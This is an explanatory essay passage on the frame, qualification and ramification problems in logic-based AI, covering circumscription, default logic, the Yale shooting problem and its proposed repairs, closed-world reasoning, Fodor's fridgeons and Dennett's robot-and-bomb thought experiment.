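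For the block in the garden, no such definition exists. Suppose the block stands in the sun all summer and fades to grey. In the colour axiom, painting is the only cause of a colour change, so the theory still proves that the block is blue. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because the axiom is false. Schubert therefore restricted his method to predictable worlds, without "booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes", and thought that its ultimate limit might be the lack of any uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

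The list also presupposes a vocabulary. If the robot moves a block while its paint is wet, its grip can smear the paint and spoil the block's colour. Nobody can state this condition in a theory that has no fluent for wetness. To repair the theory, someone has to add the fluent, work out what makes blocks wet and dry, and revise the axiom for colour.

McCarthy's circumscription and other non-monotonic methods treat the list of causes as complete by default, and a new cause can override that default. But the Yale shooting problem showed that such a default can fail to support the obvious conclusion.

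## What happens when "nothing else changes" becomes a default assumption?

Making "nothing else changes" a default removes the need to list exceptions in advance, but the first attempts to do this failed to support obvious conclusions. A default is an assumption that a reasoner makes unless it has evidence against it. For example, it assumes that a moved block keeps its colour until it learns that the block went into a pot of paint.

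A monotonic logic cannot express such a rule, because adding the exception contradicts the old axiom. If we weaken the axiom to "a moved block keeps its colour unless something interferes", we have to prove that nothing interferes, and the premises do not rule out interference that nobody has thought of. Successor state axioms avoid this problem only because we declare the list of causes complete.

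### Circumscription

To allow for open-ended exceptions, McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, proposed picking a predicate and assuming that it is true of as few things as the facts allow. Let `T(P)` be the known facts, which mention a predicate P. The circumscription of P is the formula:

`T(P) ∧ ∀P′ [ T(P′) ∧ ∀x (P′(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → P′(x)) ]`

Here P′ stands for any property. The formula means that the facts are true, and that no property which also fits the facts applies to only some of the things P applies to. A world that satisfies the formula is called a minimal model.

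Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Let P′ be the property of being A, B or C. P′ fits the facts and applies only to blocks, so the formula implies that there are no other blocks. If we add that D is a block, P′ no longer fits the facts and we can no longer draw that conclusion. If we know only that A or B is a block, there are two kinds of minimal model, so we can conclude only that either A or B is the sole block.

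To handle change, McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, minimised a predicate `ab`, for "abnormal". In a simplified notation, the main axiom is:

`holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))`

A fluent f that is true before action a is still true afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to a in that situation. This one axiom replaces the frame axioms for everything that stays true. For the pot of paint, we add an axiom stating that a block's colour is abnormal when the robot moves the block into the pot, and the existing axioms don't change. Since `ab` applies to particular fluents, an action can make a block's position abnormal without making its colour abnormal.

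Someone also has to decide which other predicates may vary while `ab` is minimised. In McCarthy's example, things normally can't fly, birds are an exception, and ostriches and penguins are exceptions among birds. If only `ab` and `flies` may vary, we get the expected answer about which birds fly. If we also let it vary which things are birds, ostriches, penguins and canaries, minimising `ab` can eliminate abnormality altogether, and we have to conclude that there are no birds. McCarthy proposed recording these choices in a separate "policy" database, a solution he considered somewhat unsatisfactory.

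### Default logic

Reiter left the axioms as they were and added a new kind of inference rule. A default has the form:

`F : M G / H`

A default rule allows a reasoner to conclude H if F is established and it is consistent to assume G. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn.

The rule looks circular, because whether G is consistent with our beliefs depends on what the other defaults add to them. Reiter avoids this circularity by starting with a guess at the final beliefs, a set of sentences E. We discard every default whose G contradicts E, treat the rest as ordinary rules that lead from F to H, and derive everything that follows from the axioms and these rules. If the result is exactly E, then E is called an extension.

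The computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz gives a small example. As Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, sets it up, Alice is in a room, Bob is not, and then Bob enters. An axiom states that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards. The frame default for this case is:

`in0(x) : M in1(x) / in1(x)`

Suppose we have a default rule that if x is in the room at time 0, and it is consistent to assume that x is there at time 1, then x is there at time 1. The axioms place Alice in the room at time 0, and we guess that the set of conclusions, E, contains the consequences of the axioms together with `in1(Alice)`. Nothing in E contradicts `in1(Alice)`, so the default applies and yields exactly the sentence we guessed. A guess that leaves Alice's position at time 1 open fails because the default still applies and adds a sentence missing from the guess. If we add an axiom that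 Alice is outside at time 1, the default no longer applies to her.

A theory can have more than one extension. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, that Republicans normally are not, and that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension but not in the other. If we accept only what is in every extension, we can't conclude that he is a pacifist or that he isn't.

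A default of this kind applies to one object at a time. If we assume by default that a block is not on another unless somebody has stated that it is, we can conclude for each named block that it isn't on block A. McCarthy pointed out that this does not establish that A is clear, but circumscribing `on` does.

### Load, wait, shoot

Researchers had assumed that these formalisms would solve the frame problem. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale University, checked whether they did, using a story with three actions. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote four axioms, which are as follows if we express death as not being alive:

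1. `holds(Alive, s0)`
2. `holds(Loaded, result(Load, s))`
3. `holds(Loaded, s) → ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ ¬holds(Alive, result(Shoot, s))`
4. `holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))`

Let s1, s2 and s3 be the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Without circumscription, the axioms imply only that the victim is alive in s0 and the gun is loaded in s1. We now make as few things abnormal as possible.

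Working forward in time, we have no reason to call anything abnormal while the gun is being loaded, so the victim is alive in s1. The same is true of the wait, so in s2 the victim is alive and the gun is loaded. Axiom 3 then makes `Alive` abnormal with respect to the shot, and the victim dies.

We can also reason backward from the shot. Suppose the shot is normal, so the victim survives. By axiom 3, the gun was not loaded in s2. It was loaded in s1, so by axiom 4 `Loaded` was abnormal with respect to waiting, meaning the gun became unloaded during the wait.

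| | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | alive | alive |
| s1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Abnormality in the story | `ab(Alive, Shoot, s2)` | `ab(Loaded, Wait, s1)` |

(The gun is still loaded in s3 of the expected model because no axiom states that shooting empties it.)

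Both models are minimal. If we remove the abnormality from the unwanted model, the gun stays loaded during the wait, and axiom 3 introduces an abnormality at the shot instead. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription doesn't favor either model. Counting abnormalities wouldn't help either, since each model has one. We can conclude only what is true in both models, which means we can conclude only that the victim is alive or dead in s3.

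Default logic gave the same result. Hanks and McDermott replaced circumscription with the default `: M ¬ab(f, a, s) / ¬ab(f, a, s)`, which treats a fluent as normal if that assumption is consistent, and obtained two extensions that match the two models. This was surprising because earlier examples with several extensions had involved rules that plainly conflicted, as in Nixon's case. Here a single rule conflicts with itself, because applying it to either the wait or the shot makes the other abnormal.

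Lifschitz objects that this test did not use Reiter's frame default, only a translation of McCarthy's theory. This is fair, but switching to the frame default does not solve the problem. The victim is alive in s2, and it is consistent to assume the victim is still alive in s3. If shooting a loaded gun kills the victim, survival implies that the gun was not loaded in s2, which blocks the default that would have kept it loaded.

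Hanks and McDermott concluded that the non-monotonic logics of the time were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. McCarthy replied in January 1986 with *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He thought it right to draw no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, since a large database should answer the questions it can and skip the rest. He agreed that the shooting example was an important problem, but was surprised by such a general conclusion from "the small amount of evidence". He suggested that all three formalisms they had tested might handle the example if the axioms were revised, and later work mostly supported him.

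### Repairs

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. The first abnormality comes at the wait in the unwanted model and at the shot in the expected one, so this rule selects the expected model. Ordinary circumscription could not express this preference, because it compares sets of abnormalities without regard to time. Shoham therefore built a separate logic, and Lifschitz devised "pointwise" circumscription, which minimises a predicate one point at a time in a stated order. Hanks and McDermott objected that this abandoned the original idea of a simple, general method. They thought the preference for late changes was now the real theory and the circumscription formula merely encoded it.

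The preference for late changes works for prediction but can fail for explanation. In a scenario Henry Kautz published in 1986, someone parks a car and later finds it gone. If two nights have passed, the thief could have come on either, but the rule implies that it was the second. The rule does worse if we reorder the shooting story so that the shot comes before the wait. Suppose we don't know whether the gun is loaded, and the victim is dead at the end. The rule then implies that the gun was empty and the victim died for no reason during the wait, because this postpones the death.

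McCarthy's policy varied which fluents are true in each situation. Andrew Baker instead kept these fixed and varied `result`, which determines the situation an action leads to. He also added axioms that guarantee a situation for every combination of fluents. There is then always a situation with a live victim and a loaded gun, and axiom 3 makes shooting abnormal there whether or not the story reaches it. Unloading the gun during the wait therefore avoids no abnormality. Letting the wait lead to a situation in which the gun is still loaded removes an abnormality and adds none, so the unwanted model is not minimal. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg express the underlying idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose.

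Baker's method also handles the reversed story if the minimisation can vary the starting situation too. Death from a loaded gun adds no abnormality, whereas death during a wait does, so we can infer that the gun was loaded. The method has trouble with chance events. If a coin shows heads and a toss may turn up either side, no axiom forces a change, so minimising change implies that the coin always stays heads. Shoham's rule gives the same wrong answer. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, also object that Baker's method needs additional axioms and a circumscription designed for each domain.

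In default logic, Hudson Turner removed the second extension by replacing implications with one-way rules. These rules let us infer from a loaded gun that the shot kills, but not from the victim's survival that the gun was empty. The drawback, according to Vo and Foo, is that we sometimes need to reason backward. If the victim turns out to be alive, we want to conclude that something happened to the gun or the shot.

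The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, describes events on a timeline instead of a tree of possible situations. Murray Shanahan developed a version based on circumscription in his 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem*. Its central axiom is roughly:

`happens(a, t1) ∧ initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬clipped(t1, f, t2) → holdsAt(f, t2)`

If an event at t1 makes f true and no event "clips" it (makes it false again) before t2, then f is true at t2. Shanahan minimised the effects of events using only the laws about effects, minimised the set of events using only the record of events, and only then applied the persistence axioms. No law gives waiting an effect, so waiting has none. Nothing later in the story can change that, so the gun is still loaded when the shot is fired.

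The event calculus can represent a coin toss by releasing `Heads` from the assumption of persistence while the coin is in the air. It can also describe simultaneous events and continuous change, such as water rising in a bath. To explain the missing car, the reasoner looks for an additional event, and a theft on either night would account for it. Indirect effects are harder to represent. Simple constraints such as "a dead person isn't walking" are manageable, but when one change sets off a chain of others, the theory has to specify which change causes which.

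### What a program can compute

A default applies only if its exception cannot be derived, and in first-order logic no program can confirm this in every case. Derivability is semi-decidable because a program that lists all proofs will eventually find a derivation of the exception if there is one. Non-derivability is not semi-decidable. If a program could confirm every case in which no proof exists, running it alongside the program that lists proofs would always settle whether the exception is derivable, which Turing proved no program can do.

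The two versions of circumscription have different drawbacks. In McCarthy's original version, we replace P′ with formulas of first-order logic. A program can list everything that follows, but the list may omit sentences that are true in all minimal models. The later version, with its "for all P′", uses second-order logic. Its models are exactly the minimal ones, but no program can list all of its consequences. McCarthy's example of the natural numbers shows why. Suppose the facts are that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is one too. Circumscribing "natural number" then yields the principle of induction. Together with the usual axioms for arithmetic, the second-order version determines which statements about addition and multiplication are true, and Gödel's work implies that no program can list all the true ones.

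Some restricted cases are easier. McCarthy called a circumscription "collapsible" if it is equivalent to a first-order formula. This holds when there are no functions and every predicate takes a single argument. Lifschitz proved that it also holds for a certain class of universal axioms without functions. The consequences of a collapsible circumscription are semi-decidable, though not always decidable.

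If the theory is propositional, with finitely many sentences and no quantifiers, a program can check every case, though the work may grow exponentially. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether a sentence is in every extension is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, which is thought to be harder than NP. Roughly, the program has to search through the candidate extensions and, for each, through the possible assignments of true and false.

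The most useful case is logic programming. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog are similar to Reiter's defaults. Prolog treats "not p" as established when it tries and fails to prove p. Lifschitz therefore describes Prolog as a partial implementation of default logic, one that already existed when Reiter published his theory. But some rules, such as the pair "p if not q" and "q if not p", make Prolog loop until it runs out of memory.

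Programs called answer set solvers can handle these two rules. They replace variables with particular objects, then search for the sets of basic facts that the rules support. Here they find two, {p} and {q}. Each set contains only basic facts and their negations, so a solver can check whether p is consistent with a set by looking for "not p" in it. With finitely many objects and time steps, the search always ends, but finding an answer set is NP-complete and can take exponential time.

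Engineers used this method for the Space Shuttle in the RCS Advisor, a 2001 program that worked out whether the crew could still manoeuvre the shuttle in space if several parts of its control system failed. One of its rules is a frame default that a wire keeps its value from one time step to the next unless there is reason to think otherwise. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch, and the program derives the other changes from rules about the circuit. Lifschitz says defaults were used here because explanation closure is not straightforward to extend to these indirect effects.

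### How far the problem is solved

Getting the right answer for a few stories doesn't show that a method works in general. In his 1994 book *Features and Fluents*, Erik Sandewall developed a way to prove how far each method can be trusted. He first defined the correct answers without non-monotonic logic, using a game in which an agent chooses actions and the world responds according to fixed rules. The intended models of a scenario are the histories that this game can produce. He then sorted scenarios into classes, for instance by whether actions can have random effects, and proved for which classes a given method selects exactly the intended models.

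One such class, K-IA, includes actions that take time and have more than one possible outcome. It assumes that fluents otherwise persist and that the reasoner has accurate and complete knowledge of what actions do. Sandewall's method PMON is provably correct for this class. It minimises "occlusion", or permission to change, instead of change itself. Tossing a coin occludes which side faces up, so the coin may land either way. Waiting doesn't occlude whether a gun is loaded, so a loaded gun stays loaded. K-IA excludes indirect effects, which later extensions of PMON address.

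Lifschitz judges that by 2001 the frame default had been "fully exonerated". Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, considers the technical problem more or less solved. This is a demanding standard, because a full solution has to handle simultaneous actions, nondeterministic effects, continuous change and indirect effects. The proofs and the working software strongly support the verdict that several methods are now adequate for research in logic-based AI. Even so, a single method may not cover every combination of these features, and a program may not be able to compute the answer in every case.

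The verdict also depends on a good choice of vocabulary. McCarthy acknowledged in 1980 that circumscription can give different results for the same facts about blocks, depending on whether one describes them using `on`, `above` or coordinates. Minimising changes in one set of predicates does not necessarily minimise them in another.

Vo and Foo point out that many of the solutions, including all the monotonic ones, also assume that the reasoner knows every action that can change a fluent and that actions always succeed. Under axiom 3 of the shooting story, for example, a shot from a loaded gun always kills. But the victim would survive if the shooter missed or a bullet-proof jacket stopped the bullet.

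## Can a finite list of conditions cover everything that might matter?

A finite list can cover everything that matters in a puzzle or a board game, because somebody has settled in advance what exists and what can happen. Outside puzzles and games, people can usually think of another condition that isn't on the list.

McCarthy and Hayes faced this problem in their telephone example. With the frame axioms in place, their premises imply that p will get into conversation with q by looking up q's number and dialling it while q is at home. They then listed seven ways this could fail. The page may be torn out, p may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, q may have got the telephone only recently, the phone system may be out of order, or q may suddenly be incapacitated. Adding a condition to the premises can exclude each of these, but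 they remarked that "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". For example, q may have unplugged the telephone to take a nap.

### Obstacles to crossing a river

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. McCarthy's standard example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The boat must not leak. In 1977 McCarthy imagined a critic who also demands that no passing hawk drop a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

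A complete list of conditions would make the rule true, but the list would be long and the rule almost impossible to apply. To use a rule with fifty conditions, a reasoner has to prove all fifty, and no one planning tomorrow's crossing can prove what hawks will do.

McCarthy's way out was to replace the list with a single "unless" clause. For moving a block x onto a block y, McCarthy wrote:

`∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))`

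If nothing prevents the robot from moving x onto y, x is on y afterwards. Separate axioms list the obstacles: x or y is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or x is too heavy. The reasoner then circumscribes `prevents`, and so assumes there are no other obstacles. If A and C are blocks with clear tops and A is not too heavy, the reasoner can conclude that nothing prevents the robot from moving A onto C. The reasoner can also conjecture that the tops are clear by circumscribing `on`.

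The main rule now stays the same when someone thinks of a new obstacle. If glue can hold a block to the table, one more axiom about `prevents` is enough. The "unless abnormal" clauses in McCarthy's later work have the same advantage.

But someone still has to supply the axioms about obstacles. Suppose a robot sees water in the bottom of the boat. If no axiom connects leaks with failed crossings, the robot will conclude that the boat is usable. McCarthy acknowledged that this conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has considered all the relevant facts. Without axioms about obstacles, the clause seems to mean only that a tool can be used for its purpose unless it can't. McCarthy thought even this had some value, because it suggests a plan to try.

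The clause also leaves open what happens when an action fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* discusses a 1987 treatment by Lifschitz, in which an action with unmet preconditions has no guaranteed effects. It is as if anyone could spend $1,000,000 at any moment, but with no guaranteed result if they don't have the money. This treatment does not distinguish actions that one cannot attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from attempts that are likely to go wrong, such as withdrawing money from an account that doesn't hold enough. The difference matters to a planner because failing partway through an action can be worse than being unable to start it, as when a boat sinks in midstream instead of staying at the bank.

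### Effects of effects

Actions can also have more effects than anyone would think to list. The ramification problem is the difficulty of stating an action's indirect effects. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) gives the example of someone who flips a switch and turns off a light. A person in the darkened room walks into a chair, and the chair falls into a television, which implodes and triggers the fire alarm.

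Listing indirect effects action by action is hard even in a simple domain. Suppose one switch belongs to n circuits, each with a bulb and another switch. Describing completely what the shared switch does requires a separate law for every combination of switch positions, which makes 2^(n+1) laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

A more economical approach is to state a general constraint once and derive the indirect effects from it. The computer scientist Fangzhen Lin showed why this is not enough with a spring-loaded suitcase that has two latches. The suitcase springs open when both latches are up:

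`up(Latch1, s) ∧ up(Latch2, s) → open(s)`

Suppose Latch 1 is down, Latch 2 is up and the suitcase is shut. Someone flips Latch 1 up. The suitcase should open, but the constraint permits another outcome:

| | Expected outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Latch 1 | up | up |
| Latch 2 | up | down |
| Suitcase | open | shut |
| Change besides the flip | the suitcase opens | Latch 2 closes |

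Both outcomes satisfy the constraint, and each involves one change besides the flip. A reasoner that minimises change can therefore conclude only that either the suitcase opens or the other latch snaps shut.

But the constraint is logically equivalent to "if Latch 1 is up and the suitcase is shut, then Latch 2 is down". Someone who sees that Latch 1 is up and the suitcase is shut can correctly infer that Latch 2 is down. The same inference is useless for predicting what a flip will do, because nothing in the suitcase pushes Latch 2 down. The constraint relates the three facts but doesn't specify which of them cause the others.

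Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, therefore added a predicate for causation. `Caused(f, v, s)` means that something causes fluent f to have the truth value v in situation s. A causal rule replaces the constraint:

`up(Latch1, s) ∧ up(Latch2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)`

*Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) sets out the other axioms, which are general. A fluent is true if something causes it to be true, and false if something causes it to be false. If nothing causes it to have either value after an action, it keeps the value it had. Lin also circumscribed `Caused` in the causal laws alone, so that the only causes are the ones these laws provide.

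Flipping Latch 1 directly causes it to be up. The only law about the position of Latch 2 concerns flipping Latch 2, so nothing causes Latch 2 to move and it stays up. With both latches up, the causal rule applies and the suitcase is open. The unwanted outcome is impossible because Latch 2 would have to fall without a cause.

A program can use causal rules to fill in the effects that a designer leaves out. Lin (2011), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, describes one that produces complete add and delete lists from these rules and the direct effects of actions. In a blocks world, the only effect the designer states for stacking block 1 on block 2 is that 1 is on 2. The designer also gives general rules, such as that a block on another block is not on the table. The program then works out that block 1 has left the table and that the top of block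 2 is no longer clear. But it can't work out preconditions, so the designer has to supply those in full.

Thielscher's method handles chains of effects. It computes the direct effects first and then applies causal relationships one at a time, from switch to bulb and from bulb to light detector, until the state satisfies every constraint. A program can extract these relationships from ordinary constraints, but only if the designer also specifies which fluents can influence which.

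Researchers disagreed about what `Caused` means. Grünwald (1998), in *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, asked whether the suitcase is open because the latches *are* up or because someone *put* them up, and preferred to model interventions that set a fluent to a value. Lifschitz defended Lin's rule by citing the philosopher John Searle's remark that causes need not be events. Gravity, for example, makes a table press on a rug without anything happening. The choice matters because under Lin's rule the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up, so nobody can shut it without also pushing a latch down.

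Vo and Foo describe a person who holds the lid closed while both latches are up. The rule doesn't allow for this, so it needs an "unless" clause of its own. The qualification problem therefore arises for indirect effects as well as direct ones.

Some constraints block an action rather than call for an indirect effect. Nobody is both married and a bachelor, and in a country with a minimum driving age, nobody is both under that age and a licensed driver. The two constraints have the same logical form, but a bachelor who marries stops being a bachelor, whereas a child who applies for a licence is still under age and is refused. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) proves that when some facts are defined in terms of others without circularity, changes in the basic facts determine all the changes in the defined ones, and no causal rules are necessary.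 For constraints that merely exclude a combination, it concludes that replacing the old fact and refusing the action are equally compatible with the constraint, so somebody who knows the domain has to choose between them.

### Treating the unlisted as false

Minimising obstacles and causes means assuming that any unlisted ones are absent. The bluntest version is the closed-world assumption, which Reiter named in 1978. It says that a basic statement counts as false if it doesn't follow from the stated facts.

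A railway timetable can cover every pair of stations by listing only the pairs with a direct train. A network with 100 stations has 9,900 ordered pairs. If 300 of them have a direct train, the timetable lists those 300, and passengers infer that the other 9,600 have none. They are right to do so because the railway company decides which trains run and has a reason to list them all.

The closed-world assumption is cruder than circumscription. Suppose we know only that A or B is a block. Neither "A is a block" nor "B is a block" follows, so the closed-world assumption treats both as false, which contradicts what we know. Circumscription avoids this contradiction.

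The harm a wrong assumption does depends on how the conclusion is used. If a medical record lists no allergy to penicillin, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked. In both cases, a program that treats the record as complete will validly derive that the patient has no allergy and prescribe penicillin.

McCarthy's example of a railway crossing shows that we can need to treat the same missing fact differently in different decisions. Suppose we want to catch a train from a station on the far side of the tracks. If a train might be coming, we should take the bridge instead of walking across the tracks. But we shouldn't conclude that a train is coming, because then we would think we were too late and give up. If we instead assumed that anything not listed as a fact was false, and no train was listed, we would conclude that the tracks were clear and walk across them.

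McCarthy noted that a program can act on its conjecture at once or look for further facts first. If a one-minute inspection would reveal a leak that would otherwise waste an hour, inspecting saves time on average when the chance of a leak is above one in sixty. This calculation also requires a list of possible problems, since someone has to think of leaks before estimating their probability.

### Which properties count

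Assuming by default that things stay as they are seems safe because most things don't change when somebody acts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1987 that whether this is true depends on which properties we count. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, and only then. When he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon.

Suppose a world has 1,000 particles with ten ordinary properties each. Switching on the fridge changes only a few of these 10,000 facts. If we add the property of being a fridgeon, about 1,000 of 11,000 facts change, which is still a minority. But suppose we instead add twenty properties, namely being a particle while the fridge has been running for less than one minute, less than two minutes, and so on up to twenty. All of these become true of every particle when the fridge starts, so about 20,000 of 30,000 facts change,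 and "most things do not change" is false.

Assuming that things stay the same works only with suitable predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that applies only to green things before some time t and only to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before t is green, and so also grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", although the two disagree about emeralds after t. Generalising from examples also works only with suitable predicates.

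A default theory cannot predict an emerald's colour after t if it treats both greenness and grueness as persisting by default. If the emerald stays green after t, it stops being grue, but to stay grue it must turn blue. Each outcome violates one default, so the logic gives no reason to prefer either. The Yale shooting problem is similar, because the logic there allows both an outcome in which the victim dies and one in which the gun becomes unloaded.

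Shanahan replied to Fodor that fridgeons are easy to represent. One definition is enough, for example:

`fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ running(Fridge, s)`

When Fodor switches on the fridge, the theory records one change, and the status of every particle follows from the definition, so nobody has to write an axiom for each particle. This reply succeeds for the technical frame problem.

It doesn't explain why "running fridge" should be a basic term and "fridgeon" a defined one. We could instead take "fridgeon" as basic, apply the persistence default to it, and define a running fridge as one that exists while particles are fridgeons. Everyone would reject this vocabulary, but nothing in the logic rules it out. The Encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem therefore treats Fodor's point as a metaphysical question about what principle excludes fridgeons.

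The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI gives grue less weight. It describes the difficulty as genuine but peripheral, because designers use a small set of fluents that represent important features of a domain, much as statisticians choose their variables. It also says that there seems to be no systematic account of how to choose fluents. Such an account would require fluents to be "projectable", Goodman's term for predicates that support inferences from observed cases to new ones, but this requirement doesn't provide a way to find such predicates.

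The choice also arises with ordinary predicates. A suitcase on a luggage rack stays where it is relative to the train while its distance from London changes every second. McCarthy had already made the general point in 1977, writing that what it means to change a single co-ordinate depends on the co-ordinate system. An engineer can pick the description that suits the task and test whether it works, but a machine that has to devise its own vocabulary needs a method for doing this.

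### Closed and open domains

A finite list of conditions is sufficient for some problems. In the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, three of each must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Saul Amarel represented each state by three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, in that order. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and eleven crossings lead from 331 to 000. This domain is closed, meaning that nothing else can matter, because the three numbers and the rules define the problem.

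McCarthy imagined giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who proposes walking to a bridge upstream. When we rule out bridges, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When we tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. We can dismiss these ideas because, by convention, a puzzle contains only what its text and common knowledge require. Someone who met the same six people beside a real river could not rely on that convention. McCarthy therefore described circumscription as a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life.

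For open domains, where no convention settles what exists, the claim that no finite list suffices is more plausible, but the examples don't prove it. There may be infinitely many possible obstacles, but one general sentence can cover infinitely many of them. "A boat with a large hole below the waterline sinks" applies to holes of every shape, whatever made them. A proof would have to show that no finite stock of general terms covers all the obstacles. McCarthy and Hayes did not attempt this, but called it "impractical" to exclude each difficulty separately.

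A complete list can be very short. "The boat will cross unless something prevents it" leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to get in. A finite set of physical laws might also govern everything that can happen to a boat, but applying them would require facts about every particle nearby. The defensible claim is that nobody has a list for open domains that is both complete and specific enough to use with the facts people can obtain.

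People manage with incomplete lists. In *Explanation closure*, Schubert considers a wall that changes colour. Painting and wallpapering may be the only possible causes in a simple world, but in a richer one someone may have sprayed, tiled or panelled the wall, or it may have decayed. Rules about what painting achieves are equally fallible, since the paint may have dried out or the brush may be the wrong size. Schubert points out that this has deterred few researchers from using such rules.

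This suggests a more modest standard, that a theory can be incomplete and still useful if people can correct it easily. McCarthy called this ease of correction elaboration tolerance. A formalism has it to the extent that people can account for new circumstances with small changes, ideally by adding a sentence. Amarel's three numbers have very little of it. They don't distinguish one missionary from another, so if we learn that only one of the missionaries can row, we have to design a new representation. A theory with names for people and an "unless" clause for rowing needs only one more axiom.

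Elaboration tolerance is a matter of degree, and default reasoning doesn't guarantee it. A new exception may conflict with an old default, and in plain default logic one default can't override another, so someone may also have to set priorities among them. Adding a condition such as wet paint may require a fluent that the theory lacks. Correction also has to come in time. A rower who notices water around her feet while she is still near the bank can turn back and amend her theory, but someone who wrongly assumes that no train is coming may be hit before she can correct the mistake.

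Each correction makes the theory longer. McCarthy observed that irrelevant facts do not harm the conclusions of circumscription, but a program with a million axioms still has to find the few that concern boats.

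## How can a reasoner find what is relevant without examining everything?

A reasoner can find relevant facts without examining everything if each task automatically brings to mind the facts that usually matter for it. But it will sometimes miss a fact that matters for an unusual reason. Philosophers disagree about whether people rely only on this method, and about whether a computer could do as well as people do.

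Checking every fact is too slow. At a thousandth of a second per fact, a robot with a million stored facts needs about 17 minutes to check them all. Many facts matter only in combination, such as a gas leak and a plan to strike a match. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and checking every pair at the same speed would take nearly 16 years.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduced the problem with a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon. R1 finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out too, and does so. The bomb is also on the wagon, and R1 knows this but has not inferred that the bomb will come out with it.

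The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will make more revolutions than the wagon has wheels.

Their third robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. The designers yell at it to act, but it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, putting each one on a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

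R1's failure is a case of the ramification problem. It considered the intended effect of its action but overlooked an indirect one, which a rule about things that ride on wagons would have supplied. R1D1 can derive indirect effects, but any set of premises has infinitely many consequences, and logic does not rank them by importance. R2D1 fails even with a perfect test of relevance, because it has to derive each implication before testing it. Labelling the implications adds to the work that R1D1 was already doing. To save time, a robot must avoid deriving most of the irrelevant implications.

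Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky on why adding axioms about relevance doesn't help. In a monotonic logic, new axioms never remove a conclusion, so all the unwanted theorems remain, along with "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". A search program could use such statements to decide what to derive next, but only if it had them before it derived anything.

More accurate knowledge wouldn't save the robot either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It believes that the wheels will make an audible noise (probability 0.7864), that there will be no live elephants in the room (0.999996), and that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves (0.997). Only the last of these matters, and the robot still has to find it. Dennett therefore denied that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, the problem of justifying beliefs about what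 one has not observed. The philosopher James Fetzer later argued that it is, but Dennett's example is a good reason to distinguish the two problems, because a robot could hold all the right beliefs and still fail to use them in time.

People seem to find what is relevant without examining everything all the time. When Dennett makes a midnight snack, he relies on facts he never reviews, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. Yet if someone told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty, he would act differently. We need to explain how a reasoner can be sensitive to so many facts while considering only a few of them.

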